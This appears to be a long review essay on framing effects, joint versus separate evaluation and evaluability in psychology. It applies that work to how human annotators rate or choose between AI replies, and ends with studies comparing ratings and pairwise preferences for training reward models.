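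Specialists didn't foresee this pattern. When Lambdin and Shaffer asked 46 members of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making to rate the same materials, 54% called the custody problem completely transparent, compared with 17% for the disease problem and 4% for the marbles problem. The specialists were about right on the marbles but badly wrong on custody. Lambdin and Shaffer advise researchers to stop relying on intuition and ask participants to guess the hypothesis at the end of each study, which takes almost no effort.

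These results are good evidence that demand effects are rare in studies like these, because participants can't comply with a hypothesis they haven't guessed. They are much weaker evidence about whether people notice that the two frames are equivalent. It is hard to believe that 93% of students failed to realise that awarding custody to one parent means denying it to the other. More likely, they found this so obvious that it didn't occur to them that anyone would study it.

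### First answers against second answers

In a separate experiment, Lambdin and Shaffer gave both versions of the same three problems to 89 students, in random order, and compared all the answers with the first answers alone. In the disease problem, 62% of all answers to the "saved" version and 34% of those to the "die" version favoured the certain programme. Among first answers, the figures were 76% and 27%. In the marbles problem, 96% chose B over A but only 33% chose D over C, and the first answers were similar. In the custody problem, most students favoured the average parent under both questions, so Shafir's effect did not appear in either analysis.

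Lambdin and Shaffer concluded that the two designs may be more interchangeable than many researchers think, because the majority preference was the same in both analyses every time. But this is a weak test, since half of "all answers" are the first answers. Comparing first answers with second answers is a stricter test. Lambdin and Shaffer don't report the second answers separately, but they can be calculated by subtracting the first answers from the published totals. For example, 55 students chose the certain programme under "saved", and 34 of them were answering that version first, so 21 of the 44 who answered it second chose the certain programme.

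| | First answers | Gap | Second answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease: chose the certain programme ("saved" / "die") | 34 of 45 / 12 of 44 | 48 points | 21 of 44 / 18 of 45 | 8 points |
| Marbles: chose the better lottery (A or B / C or D) | 43 of 45 / 17 of 44 | 57 points | 42 of 44 / 12 of 45 | 69 points |
| Custody: favoured the average parent ("award" / "deny") | 33 of 45 / 34 of 44 | −4 points | 33 of 44 / 34 of 45 | −1 point |

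In the disease problem, most of the framing effect disappears in the second answers. Neither version has a majority for the certain programme, so the famous reversal is gone too. When the answers are averaged over both positions, the more popular option under each wording is the same as in a between-subject study, but the effect is 28 points, a little over half of the 48 that a between-subject study would have found.

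The samples are small, so the second-answer gap of 8 points has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. The fall from 48 to 8 points is more reliable, because it is at least 2.3 times its standard error however each student's two answers were related. But it is the largest change among three problems, and picking out the largest makes it more likely that a big change is due to luck. Chance could easily explain the rise in the marbles problem, so it is safer to say only that the effect there did not shrink.

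The order of the two versions was random, so settled opinions can't explain why the gap fell in the disease problem. Answering once somehow changed the second answer, but it did not make everyone consistent. If every student had repeated their first choice, the second-answer gap would have been −48 points, because the students who read "saved" second had mostly gambled under "die". If the first answer had no influence, the gap would have been about 48. A gap of 8 would appear if roughly four in ten students repeated their first choice and the rest answered as though they had not seen the other version. Based on the counts, at least 25 of the 89 students changed their choice between versions.

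Second answers changed on the disease problem, whose hypothesis students guessed most often, but not on the marbles problem, which hardly anyone understood. This pattern fits the transparency argument, but it is suggestive at best, because only two of the problems produced a framing effect at all and the guesses came from different students.

### Hiding the connection

Researchers who run within-subject framing studies usually try to disguise the second version by leaving a gap in time, inserting unrelated questions or mixing several problems in random order. *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* (Wyszynski and Diederich, 2022) describes these methods and adds that framing effects are often smaller within subjects than between subjects despite them.

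In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave 292 Princeton students both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between. They renamed the programmes so that students wouldn't recognise the repetition from the labels. In the first answers, 25% chose the gamble under "saved" and 57% under "die", a gap of 32 points. 72% of students made the same choice both times. Of the 28% who switched, three-quarters switched in the direction expected from the framing.

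By the same calculation as before, the effect averaged over first and second answers was 14 points, since about 21% of students switched in the predicted direction and 7% in the opposite one. The effect among first answers was 32 points, so the effect among second answers must have been about −4, or effectively none. LeBoeuf and Shafir also used a problem in which students voted for one of two candidates whose policies stayed the same while the status quo changed. There the effect fell from 16 points among first answers to about −5 among second answers. Students' first answers still influenced their second, even though the names had been changed and the students had done nearly an hour of other work in between.

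In three experiments, Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018, *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*) varied how well they hid the link between the two versions of a question. They tested risky choices, like the disease problem, and attribute framing, in which people judge one thing described in positive or negative terms, such as beef that is 75% lean or 25% fat. Framing effects were measurable even with no filler questions and no delay, and the researchers found no convincing evidence that hiding the link brought a worthwhile benefit. This goes against the common assumption that participants will override their first reaction when the test is undisguised.

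Lambdin and Shaffer's results are consistent with this. Half of their students saw both versions on one page and half saw them on separate pages, and the difference between the groups was not significant. They say they could have detected a difference of 20 percentage points. But with about 44 students in each group and shares near 50%, the standard formula gives a detectable difference closer to 30 points, so they could have missed a moderate benefit from separate pages.

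None of this shows that a within-subject study recovers the full between-subject effect. An effect can shrink by half and still be measurable. If it shrinks by about the same amount in the masked and unmasked versions, comparing the two won't reveal the loss. Comparing them with participants' first answers would, and a few filler items are a poor substitute for that comparison.

A more radical way to disguise the paired frames is to give people so many problems that they can't match them up. Wyszynski and Diederich analysed 16,432 choices by 43 students, who each faced hundreds of variations on the disease problem with different numbers of people and different probabilities, and had one or three seconds to respond. They chose the gamble in 60.1% of trials framed as losses and 39.9% of those framed as gains, a difference of about 20 points even though they had seen both frames many times.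 Annotators also work quickly through long batches, though few have to decide in three seconds.

### Consistent answers can still follow the frame

A participant who gives the same answer twice may have recognized that both wordings describe the same problem, or may have kept to the answer the first wording prompted. LeBoeuf and Shafir's most useful finding distinguishes these two explanations. They measured each student's need for cognition, a questionnaire score for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the disease problem, 79% of the high scorers were consistent, compared with 65% of the low scorers. These rates alone don't show whether the high scorers resisted framing or kept to their first answer.

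But the frame equally affected the first answers of students with high and low need for cognition. Those with high need for cognition were better at noticing that they had seen the problem before, and so better at matching their earlier answer, which the frame had already influenced. This explanation fits a study by Levin and colleagues, cited by LeBoeuf and Shafir, in which the two versions were a week apart and need for cognition did not predict consistency.

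Asking for reasons doesn't seem to help either. In another experiment with 365 students and seven problems, LeBoeuf and Shafir asked half the participants to explain each choice. Every problem still produced a clear framing effect, and the explanations did not reliably reduce it. In the cancer-treatment problem, the effect was larger among those who gave explanations, though with so many comparisons this may be due to chance. Nothing in these results suggests that requiring annotators to write a justification would remove the influence of the question's wording.

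A low flip rate is a reason to trust the labels only if the two groups' first answers also agree, because annotators can answer consistently while the frame still influences them. If the first answers are 30 points apart, consistency is very weak evidence that the labels are reliable.

### When people think the answers should differ

The argument so far has assumed that people who saw the equivalence would accept it. Frisch (1989) tested this assumption in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*. She had 31 students answer nine pairs of problems on a computer, never two from the same pair in a row. She then showed them each pair together and asked whether the two situations should be treated the same way or differently.

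In the disease problem, 65% of the students had answered the two versions differently, but only 10% said the versions should be treated differently. Frisch calls this a true framing effect, because the students had made a mistake by their own standards. In another pair, students said how often they would play tennis with a painful elbow, either as a member of a club that had cost them $300 or as someone who just enjoyed the game. Here 77% gave different answers, and about three-quarters said the situations did call for different answers. Economists would say that money already spent shouldn't affect the decision, but most of the students disagreed, so Frisch calls this a pseudo framing effect.

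The 65% needs some discounting. Students answered the disease problem on a scale from 1 to 10, and if any change counts as a different answer, the figure includes people who moved from 6 to 7 for no particular reason. With only 31 students, the percentages are also rough. But the method is valuable because it lets researchers settle whether a new wording is a frame or a criterion change without relying on their own opinion. They can show annotators both wordings after labelling and ask whether the same reply should win under each.

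Aczel and colleagues suggest that their findings favour accounts in which the two versions of a framing task are not really identical, which would explain why participants feel no need to reconcile their answers. That may be right for some problems, but it fits poorly with the disease problem in Frisch's study, where nine in ten students accepted that the two versions should be treated alike, even though most had answered them differently.

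### Moral and fairness judgements

Much of what annotators judge, such as whether a reply is harmful or unfair to someone, is closer to a moral question than to a lottery. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, on how positive and negative framing affects moral judgements. The average effect in between-subject designs was half a standard deviation, but it fell to 0.22, a small effect, after correction for publication bias (journals' tendency to publish positive results).

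Philosophers had used framing effects to argue that moral judgements are unreliable, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that all the earlier experiments were between-subject. They therefore tested four types of moral framing effect by giving the same people both versions. One might expect people to correct their moral judgements in this design, since most believe that the morality of an act doesn't depend on how it is described.

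Training in ethics doesn't appear to make people correct the effect. Professional philosophers judging familiar moral dilemmas shifted their answers with the order of the scenarios at least as much as other people did, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that high academic expertise reduced neither order effects nor framing effects. An order effect requires a person to see both scenarios, so the philosophers had the chance to compare their answers, as well as a professional reason to do so. *Moral preference reversals* reports a reversal that persists when the same people do both tasks. Its experiments compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act separately, but the difference reversed when they judged the two acts together.

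Wording also affects judgements of fairness. Gamliel and Peer (2010), in *Attribute framing affects the perceived fairness of health care allocation principles*, described a hospital with 50 heart patients and 25 hearts. Some students rated rules for choosing who would receive a heart, and others rated the equivalent rules for choosing who would not. Students rated giving hearts to the patients who needed them most as fairer than withholding them from those who needed them least, although the same 25 patients would receive hearts either way. Across three such scenarios, the effect was a little over half a standard deviation for rules based on need, merit or waiting time, and practically zero for a random draw. The study was between-subject, so it gives no flip rate.

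In a within-subject experiment reported in *A matter of principle or a matter of money?* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2026), people revised their fairness ratings quite readily. The 334 participants earned tokens, saw how a third party had redistributed them within a pair, and rated the fairness of the result. They rated it again after learning what the tokens were worth. First ratings strongly predicted second ratings, but people who turned out to have earned more raised their ratings by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale for each extra euro. Chugunova and Luhan treat money as a frame because the redistribution itself had not changed. This is a loose use of the word, because different types of token had different values. Two people with equal numbers of tokens could discover that they had earned unequal amounts, which is a fair reason to change a rating.

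### Which problems invite correction

People seem most likely to correct a framing effect when they can see in one step that the two versions are equivalent and agree that they should therefore answer both the same way. One of Frisch's pairs described the same petrol prices as a 5-cent surcharge for using a card or a 5-cent discount for paying cash. Nobody thought the two should be treated differently, and there was no framing effect. In the disease problem, people have to subtract to see the equivalence, and most of the effect disappears in their second answers. In the marbles problem, they have to notice that some of the outcomes have been merged, and even students with both pairs in front of them kept choosing the worse lottery. The equivalence in the custody problem is easy to see, but the problem doesn't show correction, because Lambdin and Shaffer's students showed no effect in their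 first answers either.

For preference labels, asking which reply is better and then which is worse is most like the petrol-price example, at least while the same two replies are on the screen. A within-subject study of that wording will probably understate its effect on annotators who see only one question. A change of layout is different because most annotators would agree that the position of a reply or the width of a column shouldn't affect their choice, but wouldn't necessarily know whether it had, or in which direction. An annotator who judges one pair in a wide column and a different pair in a narrow one has no earlier answer to match, and so has nothing to correct even after noticing the change.

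## Why do judgements change when two options are seen side by side?

In 1999 the psychologist Birnbaum asked one group of people how large the number 9 is, and another group how large 221 is. Both groups answered on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"), and the average rating was higher for 9. Anyone who saw both numbers would rate 221 as larger. Birnbaum proposed that the two groups used different standards of comparison. People who see 9 compare it with other single-digit numbers, most of which are smaller, while people who see 221 compare it with other three-digit numbers, most of which are larger. If he is right, ratings from separate groups can put two things in the wrong order even when nobody has made a mistake.

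The result depends on the scale. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) replicated it in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* with the original scale, on which 9 received an average rating of 6.1 and 221 an average of 4.5. But participants rated 221 as larger when they used an unnumbered slider or a scale from 1 to 1,000. Over half of the people who rated 9 on the original scale gave it a 9, apparently because they thought they should compare it with the numbers on the scale.

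But Birnbaum's general point still held. On the slider, people rated 9 as larger than 009, presumably because the zeros made them think of three-digit numbers. They also rated −2 as larger than 2, since seeing a negative number reminds people that numbers can be much smaller.

An annotator who scores one reply at a time also needs a standard to judge it against. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade asked people about two unrelated problems, multiple myeloma (a cancer) among the elderly and cyanide fishing on coral reefs. People thought the cancer was more important when they saw the problems side by side, but thought the fishing was more important when they saw them separately, probably because they then compared the cancer with other diseases and the fishing with other environmental problems. Similarly, a score of 7 for a limerick and a score of 7 for medical advice may reflect very different standards.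 Two replies to the same prompt are safer to compare, although an annotator may still hold a reply that looks like a text message to a different standard from one that looks like an encyclopaedia article.

### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

Sometimes people have no standard for judging an attribute on its own. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students in Chicago what salary they would pay a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered $33,200 to the more experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the more experienced one and $32,700 to the one with better grades.

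Hsee's explanation is that the students could tell a good grade average from a poor one, because their own university used the same scale, but had no idea whether 70 programs was a lot. A student who saw one candidate therefore relied mostly on the grades. A student who saw both could compare 70 with 10, and so gave experience more weight. Seeing both candidates helped much less with judging the grades, which were already easy to judge. The preference reverses if the quality that is hard to judge alone matters enough and the options differ enough on it.

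This account predicts the direction of any reversal, since the option that is better on the hard-to-judge quality should do better side by side. Researchers can also measure which quality is hard to judge rather than rely on their own opinion. Hsee asked the students who had seen one candidate how clear an idea they had of each quality, on a scale from 1 to 4. They averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs. However, the side-by-side preference for the experienced candidate could have been due to chance (p = 0.1). The evidence that comparison changed how much weight experience received is much stronger than the evidence that it produced this preference.

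A quality is easy to judge when people know what values it can take. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, showed this with 294 students, who each rated one applicant's potential from 0 to 10. The applicant had taken an unfamiliar exam, and the researchers varied her score and what the students knew about the exam.

| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
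|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| The worst is 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

An extra 300 points on the exam raised an applicant's rating by 0.7 when students knew nothing about the scores, and by 5.3 when they knew the range. Students who knew only the average mostly separated applicants into those above it and those below it.

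So whether a quality is hard to judge depends on the judge. Unlike most crowdworkers, a pharmacist can tell whether the dose in a reply is normal without seeing another reply. Experience with the task should help too, because someone who has scored 200 replies to similar questions has a fair idea of the range, even if only one reply is on the screen. Because people remember what they saw earlier, Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as the two ends of a continuum.

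In the best test of the theory, Hsee eliminated a reversal. He asked 202 students what they would pay for two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had a distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound, but only some learned that most models have a distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%.

| | 5 discs, less distortion | 20 discs, more distortion |
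|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, side by side | $228 | $204 |
| Range unknown, one alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range known, side by side | $222 | $186 |
| Range known, one alone | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, students who saw only one machine offered more for the higher-capacity machine, while students who saw both offered more for the better-sounding one. When one sentence of background information gave the range, both groups preferred the better-sounding machine. Among students who saw only one machine, the price offered for the higher-capacity machine fell by $79, while the price for the better-sounding one rose by only $10. Students hadn't realised that 0.01% was close to the worst on the market.

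The "Dr Fox" studies of teaching are a closer parallel to AI replies. In these studies, students rated slick lecturers with little to say above duller lecturers who covered the material in depth. Marsh suggested in 1984 that students can judge a lecturer's expressiveness from one lecture because they have heard many lecturers, but have no such standard for how much of the subject a lecture should cover. He predicted, but did not show, that students would give more credit for content if they compared a thin lecture with a full one. The CD changer results would lead us to expect the same.

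### A missing document

Suppose a user asks which documents to bring when registering a used car. The warm reply lists five documents. The plain reply lists the same five plus proof of insurance, which the office requires. To a reader who doesn't know the rules, the shorter list looks complete until they see it beside the longer one and notice that proof of insurance is missing.

Suppose also that annotators score replies out of 10. They start from 5, add 2 for a friendly tone, and subtract 3 if they notice that a document is missing. Only 10% notice when they see the warm reply alone, but 75% notice when they see both.

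| | Share who notice the gap | Average for the warm reply | Average for the plain reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reply alone | 10% | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Side by side | 75% | 4.75 | 5.0 |

The warm reply scores 1.7 points higher than the other reply when annotators see the two separately, and a quarter of a point lower when they see them together. Only the share of annotators who notice the gap changes between the two cases, while the replies and the value annotators put on friendliness and completeness stay the same.

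Choices between the replies reverse more sharply than their average scores do. When annotators see both replies together, the 75% who notice the gap give the warm reply 4 and the plain one 5, so they choose the plain one. When a researcher instead builds pairs from the separate scores, the warm reply has the higher score in 90% of them, because 90% of the annotators who saw it alone gave it a 7.

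Scores and choices can also disagree when everyone sees both replies. If 60% of annotators notice the gap, the warm reply averages 5.2 and the plain one 5.0, yet 60% choose the plain one. Those who miss the gap prefer the warm reply by 2 points, and those who notice it prefer the plain one by only 1, but a choice counts the same however strong the preference is. Hsee and colleagues distinguish the evaluation mode (whether people see the options together) from the evaluation scale (the kind of answer they give). Much of the research on AI outputs compares separate scores with side-by-side choices, which changes both at once. To isolate the effect of seeing both replies, a researcher has to ask for the same kind of answer each time, as Hsee did with salaries and prices.

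The example makes comparison look better than it is in one respect. Hsee and colleagues assume that people know which direction is better, such as less distortion or more experience. An annotator who sees a sixth document on only one list learns that the replies differ, but not which of them is right. If the model had invented the sixth document, the longer list would look just as thorough, and an annotator who didn't check would prefer it.

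Comparison also doesn't help annotators notice a flaw that both replies share. If neither reply mentions insurance, the annotator sees two matching lists of five items. This must happen fairly often when both replies come from the same model.

### When more looks like less

Hsee (1998) found that people who see only one option sometimes value the larger option less than other people value the smaller one. He asked people what they would pay for a dinnerware set in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, for a total of 31 intact pieces. Among people who saw only one set, those shown the smaller set offered more than those shown the larger one, while people who saw both sets offered more for the larger one.

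The evaluability account also explains this. Few students know whether 24 intact pieces is a lot for the money, but everybody can see that a set with broken saucers is defective. Weaver and Garcia explain the pattern differently in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*. In four studies, they found that people roughly average the parts of a bundle when they see it alone and add them up when they see it next to another. For example, adding a credit union job to a CV that already lists Goldman Sachs makes it less appealing to an employer who reads only that CV, because the job brings down the average.

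Suppose an AI reply makes two excellent points, which an annotator rates 9 each, and a longer version adds a mediocre point rated 5. The longer version has a lower average, 7.7 instead of 9, but a higher total, 23 instead of 18. If annotators behave like Weaver and Garcia's participants, padding will hurt a reply when they score it alone but help it when they compare replies side by side. This assumes that they don't penalize the longer reply for taking more time to read.

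People who see one option at a time sometimes barely respond to quantity. In a 1992 study, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. According to Hsee and colleagues, Frederick and Fischhoff (1998) found that people responded much more strongly to quantity when each person valued goods of several sizes than when separate groups valued one size each.

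Similarly, annotators who see AI replies of several lengths will probably react to length more than annotators who see only one length, partly because the other replies give them a useful reference and partly because of the sensitisation that Greenwald described.

### Differences that fade after the choice

In the examples so far, comparison has mostly helped people see something they cared about, but it can also make a difference look more important than it will be to someone who ends up with only one option. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine they had published a book of their poems and to rate, from 1 to 9, how happy they would be with its sales. Some students compared four sales figures and rated them all, while others saw and rated only one.

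| Copies sold | 0 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared all four | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| Saw one figure | 2.2 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 7.9 |

Students who compared the figures expected 240 sales to make them 5.2 points happier than 80 sales. Among students who each saw one figure, the difference was 0.7 points. Students expected to feel bad about selling nothing whether or not they could compare it with another figure. Hsee and Zhang argue that people who see a single value can tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or how bad. Comparison therefore exaggerates differences of degree, such as 80 sales against 240, but tends not to exaggerate differences between good and bad.

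They also tested this with real rewards. Students at a Chinese university could write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or write about a success while eating a 5-gram chocolate. Of those who compared the options, 65% chose the failure and the bigger chocolate, whether they were choosing for themselves or for someone else. But among students who were given one option without knowing about the other, those who wrote about a success were much happier, averaging 2.4 on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with −0.7 for those who wrote about a failure. The students choosing for others predicted that the bigger chocolate would be 2.2 points more enjoyable, but students who were given only one option enjoyed their chocolate about equally, whichever size they ate.

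Hsee and Zhang ran an experiment to separate the effect of comparing options from poor prediction in general. Students read lists of pleasant or unpleasant words. Students who predicted their feelings about a single list came close to what readers of that list reported, but those who compared several lists exaggerated the effect of reading 25 words instead of 10. The exaggeration should disappear when people already know how to judge each value alone, and when Hsee and Zhang replaced the sales figures with a professor's grades for the book, the two sets of ratings were almost identical.

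Birnbaum's objection applies to this evidence too. A student who imagines selling 80 copies may feel very happy compared with selling none. Another who imagines selling 240 may choose the same number but judge by a higher standard. Equal ratings from separate groups therefore don't prove equal happiness, just as a higher rating for −2 doesn't prove that people think it is larger than 2. The separate ratings may have missed a real difference, in which case the people who compared the options exaggerated less than it appears.

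In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the experiments and reproduced the pattern for book sales. But FORRT's replication entry *Distinction Bias* lists the overall outcome as mixed, so the other experiment apparently gave less support.

An annotator who sees two replies side by side may choose one just because its layout is slightly neater or its opening sentence is smoother. The user will read only one reply and may never think about either feature. If Hsee and Zhang are right, side-by-side labels will give too much weight to many such small differences.

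### Is comparison more rational?

The dinnerware study is the best argument for showing people both options. The larger set contained everything in the smaller one and seven more usable pieces, so anyone who just wants dinnerware should pay at least as much for it. People did so when they saw both sets. Hsee and colleagues conclude that joint evaluation is better in most cases because it makes trade-offs explicit.

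They also cite a 1993 study by Frisch and Jones, who asked people to describe a decision that had turned out very well or very badly. The good decisions differed from the bad ones mainly in that people had considered alternatives first. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people may remember the alternatives they ignored more easily when a decision has turned out badly.

Hsee and colleagues give a counterexample in which a customer chooses between two pairs of loudspeakers. In the shop, the customer hears that the ugly pair sounds slightly better and buys it. At home, the customer has nothing to compare the sound with but still sees that the speakers are ugly, and would have been happier with the other pair. The same could happen with anything from pianos to houses, since people usually choose between several options and then live with one.

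The loudspeaker argument works because the buyer wants an enjoyable experience, and Hsee and colleagues limit it to such decisions. People often want more than enjoyment from an AI reply. A user who sees only the warm reply about car registration, not the longer list, will probably like it, but the office will still turn them away for not having proof of insurance. Missing content can do harm even if the reader doesn't notice it, while a small difference in tone matters mainly if the reader would notice it without a comparison. This is a reason to trust comparison more for judging what a reply contains, provided the annotator can tell which version is right, than for judging how pleasant it is to read.

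Even then, the result depends on what the reply is compared with. Hsee advises job candidates whose strengths are hard to judge alone to try to be interviewed alongside a rival, and candidates with obvious strengths to avoid it. Whoever selects the pairs for an annotation project makes the same decision for every reply. A complete but dull reply benefits from appearing beside an incomplete one, but not beside one that is equally complete and better written.

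In other cases, neither judgement is clearly wrong. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White asked people in 1992 about two ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When people saw the settlements side by side, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable, but when people rated them one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. Hsee and colleagues suggest that people can't easily tell whether $600 is a good settlement without a comparison, but can recognise unequal treatment immediately. Bazerman and two other colleagues later proposed that people who compare options attend more to what they think they should care about, in this case the money, while people who see one option follow what they want, which is not to get less than the neighbour.

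Both explanations could be true, and neither establishes which settlement people ought to prefer. Taking the extra $100 is sensible, but so is caring about equal treatment. Annotators face similar conflicts when they judge whether a reply is fair or respectful. The seven extra pieces of dinnerware showed which way of asking produced the worse judgement, but there may be no equivalent evidence for judgements about replies.

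## Do ratings and pairwise choices agree on AI outputs?

To find out which of the two replies about car registration is better, a researcher can ask annotators to rate each reply alone (separate ratings), rate both with the pair on the screen (side-by-side ratings), or choose one of the pair (choices). Separate and side-by-side ratings use the same response scale and differ only in presentation. Annotators see both replies when they give side-by-side ratings or choices, so those two methods differ only in response scale. Separate ratings and choices differ in both respects, so a disagreement between them could come from either.

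Researchers turn ratings into a preference by comparing them. A reply rated 6 beats a reply rated 5, and two replies rated 6 tie. These ties account for much of the disagreement researchers have found between ratings and pairwise choices.

### Six pairs in ten

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared ratings of single replies with choices between pairs. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote the replies, and 26 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform judged them. Half of the workers rated single replies from 1 to 7. The other half saw 500 pairs made from the same replies and chose the better one or "equal", an option they were told on screen to use sparingly. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three, picked at random. The table gives the share of pairs with each combination of rating result and choice.

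| | Choice: equal | Choice: reply 1 | Choice: reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: reply 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: reply 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs and different results for 59.4%. When GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, judged about 42,000 pairs by both methods, its results differed for 58%. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.)

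The ratings favoured one reply and the choices the other in only 14.2% of the human pairs. In another 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, usually because the ratings tied. About 80% of the ratings were above the middle of the scale, and workers gave many replies a perfect 7. An annotator who would give both replies a 7 may still prefer one of them, and only a choice can record that preference.

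Even when both methods produced a winner, which happened for 41.5% of pairs, they picked opposite winners about a third of the time, compared with half the time by chance. Including ties, they agreed on 40.6% of pairs, only a little more than the roughly 33% expected from two unrelated sets of answers with the same totals.

But some of this disagreement would exist without any change of method. Different people gave the ratings and the choices, and a second group of choosers would also have disagreed with the first. The two ratings in a pair may also have come from different workers, so a harsh worker could have lowered one reply's score without rating the other. Bansal and colleagues repeated the analysis with different random sets of three workers and found that the disagreement rate was stable, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. Working out how much of the disagreement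 came from the method would still require the baseline described earlier, the disagreement between two sets of answers collected in the same way.

Ratings and pairwise choices also disagreed somewhat more often when the two replies were similar in quality. The replies' ratings differed by 1.58 points on average when both methods picked the same winner, and by 1.28 points when they picked opposite winners.

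### What annotators looked at

In a smaller exercise, Bansal and colleagues asked workers to explain their answers. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling" and named each of two people only once. Neither reply contained a blank. The first was a short question about who was better at peeling oranges, and the second was a story that was far too long and gave away the answer at the end. The raters gave the first reply a 4 and the second a 2, and explained which rules each had broken. Two of the three workers who chose between the replies preferred the story, and one of them found the other reply boring in comparison.

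A person who rates one reply has little to judge it by except the instructions. A person who sees two replies that both ignore the instructions may look for another difference between them, which here was how entertaining they were. This fits the earlier point that comparison doesn't expose a flaw both replies share. But it is a single example, and it conflicts with the paper's summary, which is that people rate denser replies higher but put accuracy first when they choose. In the peeling task, the choosers preferred the denser reply and the raters penalised it. The explanations are good evidence that the two groups sometimes apply different criteria, but poor evidence of which criteria each method favours in general.

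A test in an appendix comes closer to isolating the effect of presentation, because it used the same scale of 1 to 7 whether raters saw the two replies in a pair together or separately. The preferences implied by the two sets of ratings disagreed on 58% of 500 comparisons.

If this figure came from people, it would suggest that presentation matters at least as much as the form of the answer. But Bansal and colleagues don't state whether people or GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the side-by-side ratings. The number of comparisons matches the human sample, and they refer to "annotators" in their explanation, but they use that word for AI judges too. They also don't separate ties from reversals or report how often two sets of separate ratings disagree. Chance disagreement would be around two-thirds, so 58% could mean that seeing the other reply changes many judgements, or just that the ratings were very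 noisy.

### Which model won

The disagreement also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues had too few human labels to train on, so they trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B generated 64 replies, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected replies against replies from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, both by choosing and by rating.

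When people chose between replies, an ordinary Alpaca reply won 33.9% of the time, a reply picked by the ratings-trained reward model 39.2%, and a reply picked by the choice-trained one 45.1%. When people rated replies, the gains over ordinary replies were about 5 points for the ratings-trained reward model and 4.3 for the choice-trained one. The choice-trained model's 5.9-point lead therefore disappeared when people rated the replies. Bansal and colleagues say that each evaluation method favours the reward model trained by the same method, but this is a generous reading of the human results, because the ratings-trained model's 0.7-point lead is far too small to mean anything with 553 instructions.

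With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator and a different type of reward model, the order did reverse. The ratings-trained reward model led by 5.7 points under ratings, and the choice-trained one led by 3.4 under choices. The reversal persisted after the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the same formula, so different training formulas can't explain it. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had also produced the training labels. Each reward model was trained on its judgments under one method, so it is not very surprising that GPT-3.5-Turbo favored that reward model's results when it evaluated them by the same method.

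### Rating and choosing with both replies in view

Results from a larger Nvidia project, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), are much more reassuring. Annotators saw a prompt and two replies. They rated each reply on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't call a tie, but they could declare both replies invalid. Because they could see both replies throughout, the study compares side-by-side ratings with choices, and only the response scale differs.

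Preference strength and the difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. So a five-point scale misses some differences that people can see, as the ties in the earlier study also suggested.

The gap between 0.90 and 40.6% can't be put down to presentation, because the figures are different kinds of measure and other features of the Nvidia study raise its figure. The same people gave the ratings and the preferences in one sitting, ratings first. Someone who has just rated A 4 and B 2 for helpfulness is unlikely to say that B is better, even if they might have chosen B when asked only to choose. This tendency to stay consistent also makes within-subject framing effects look small.

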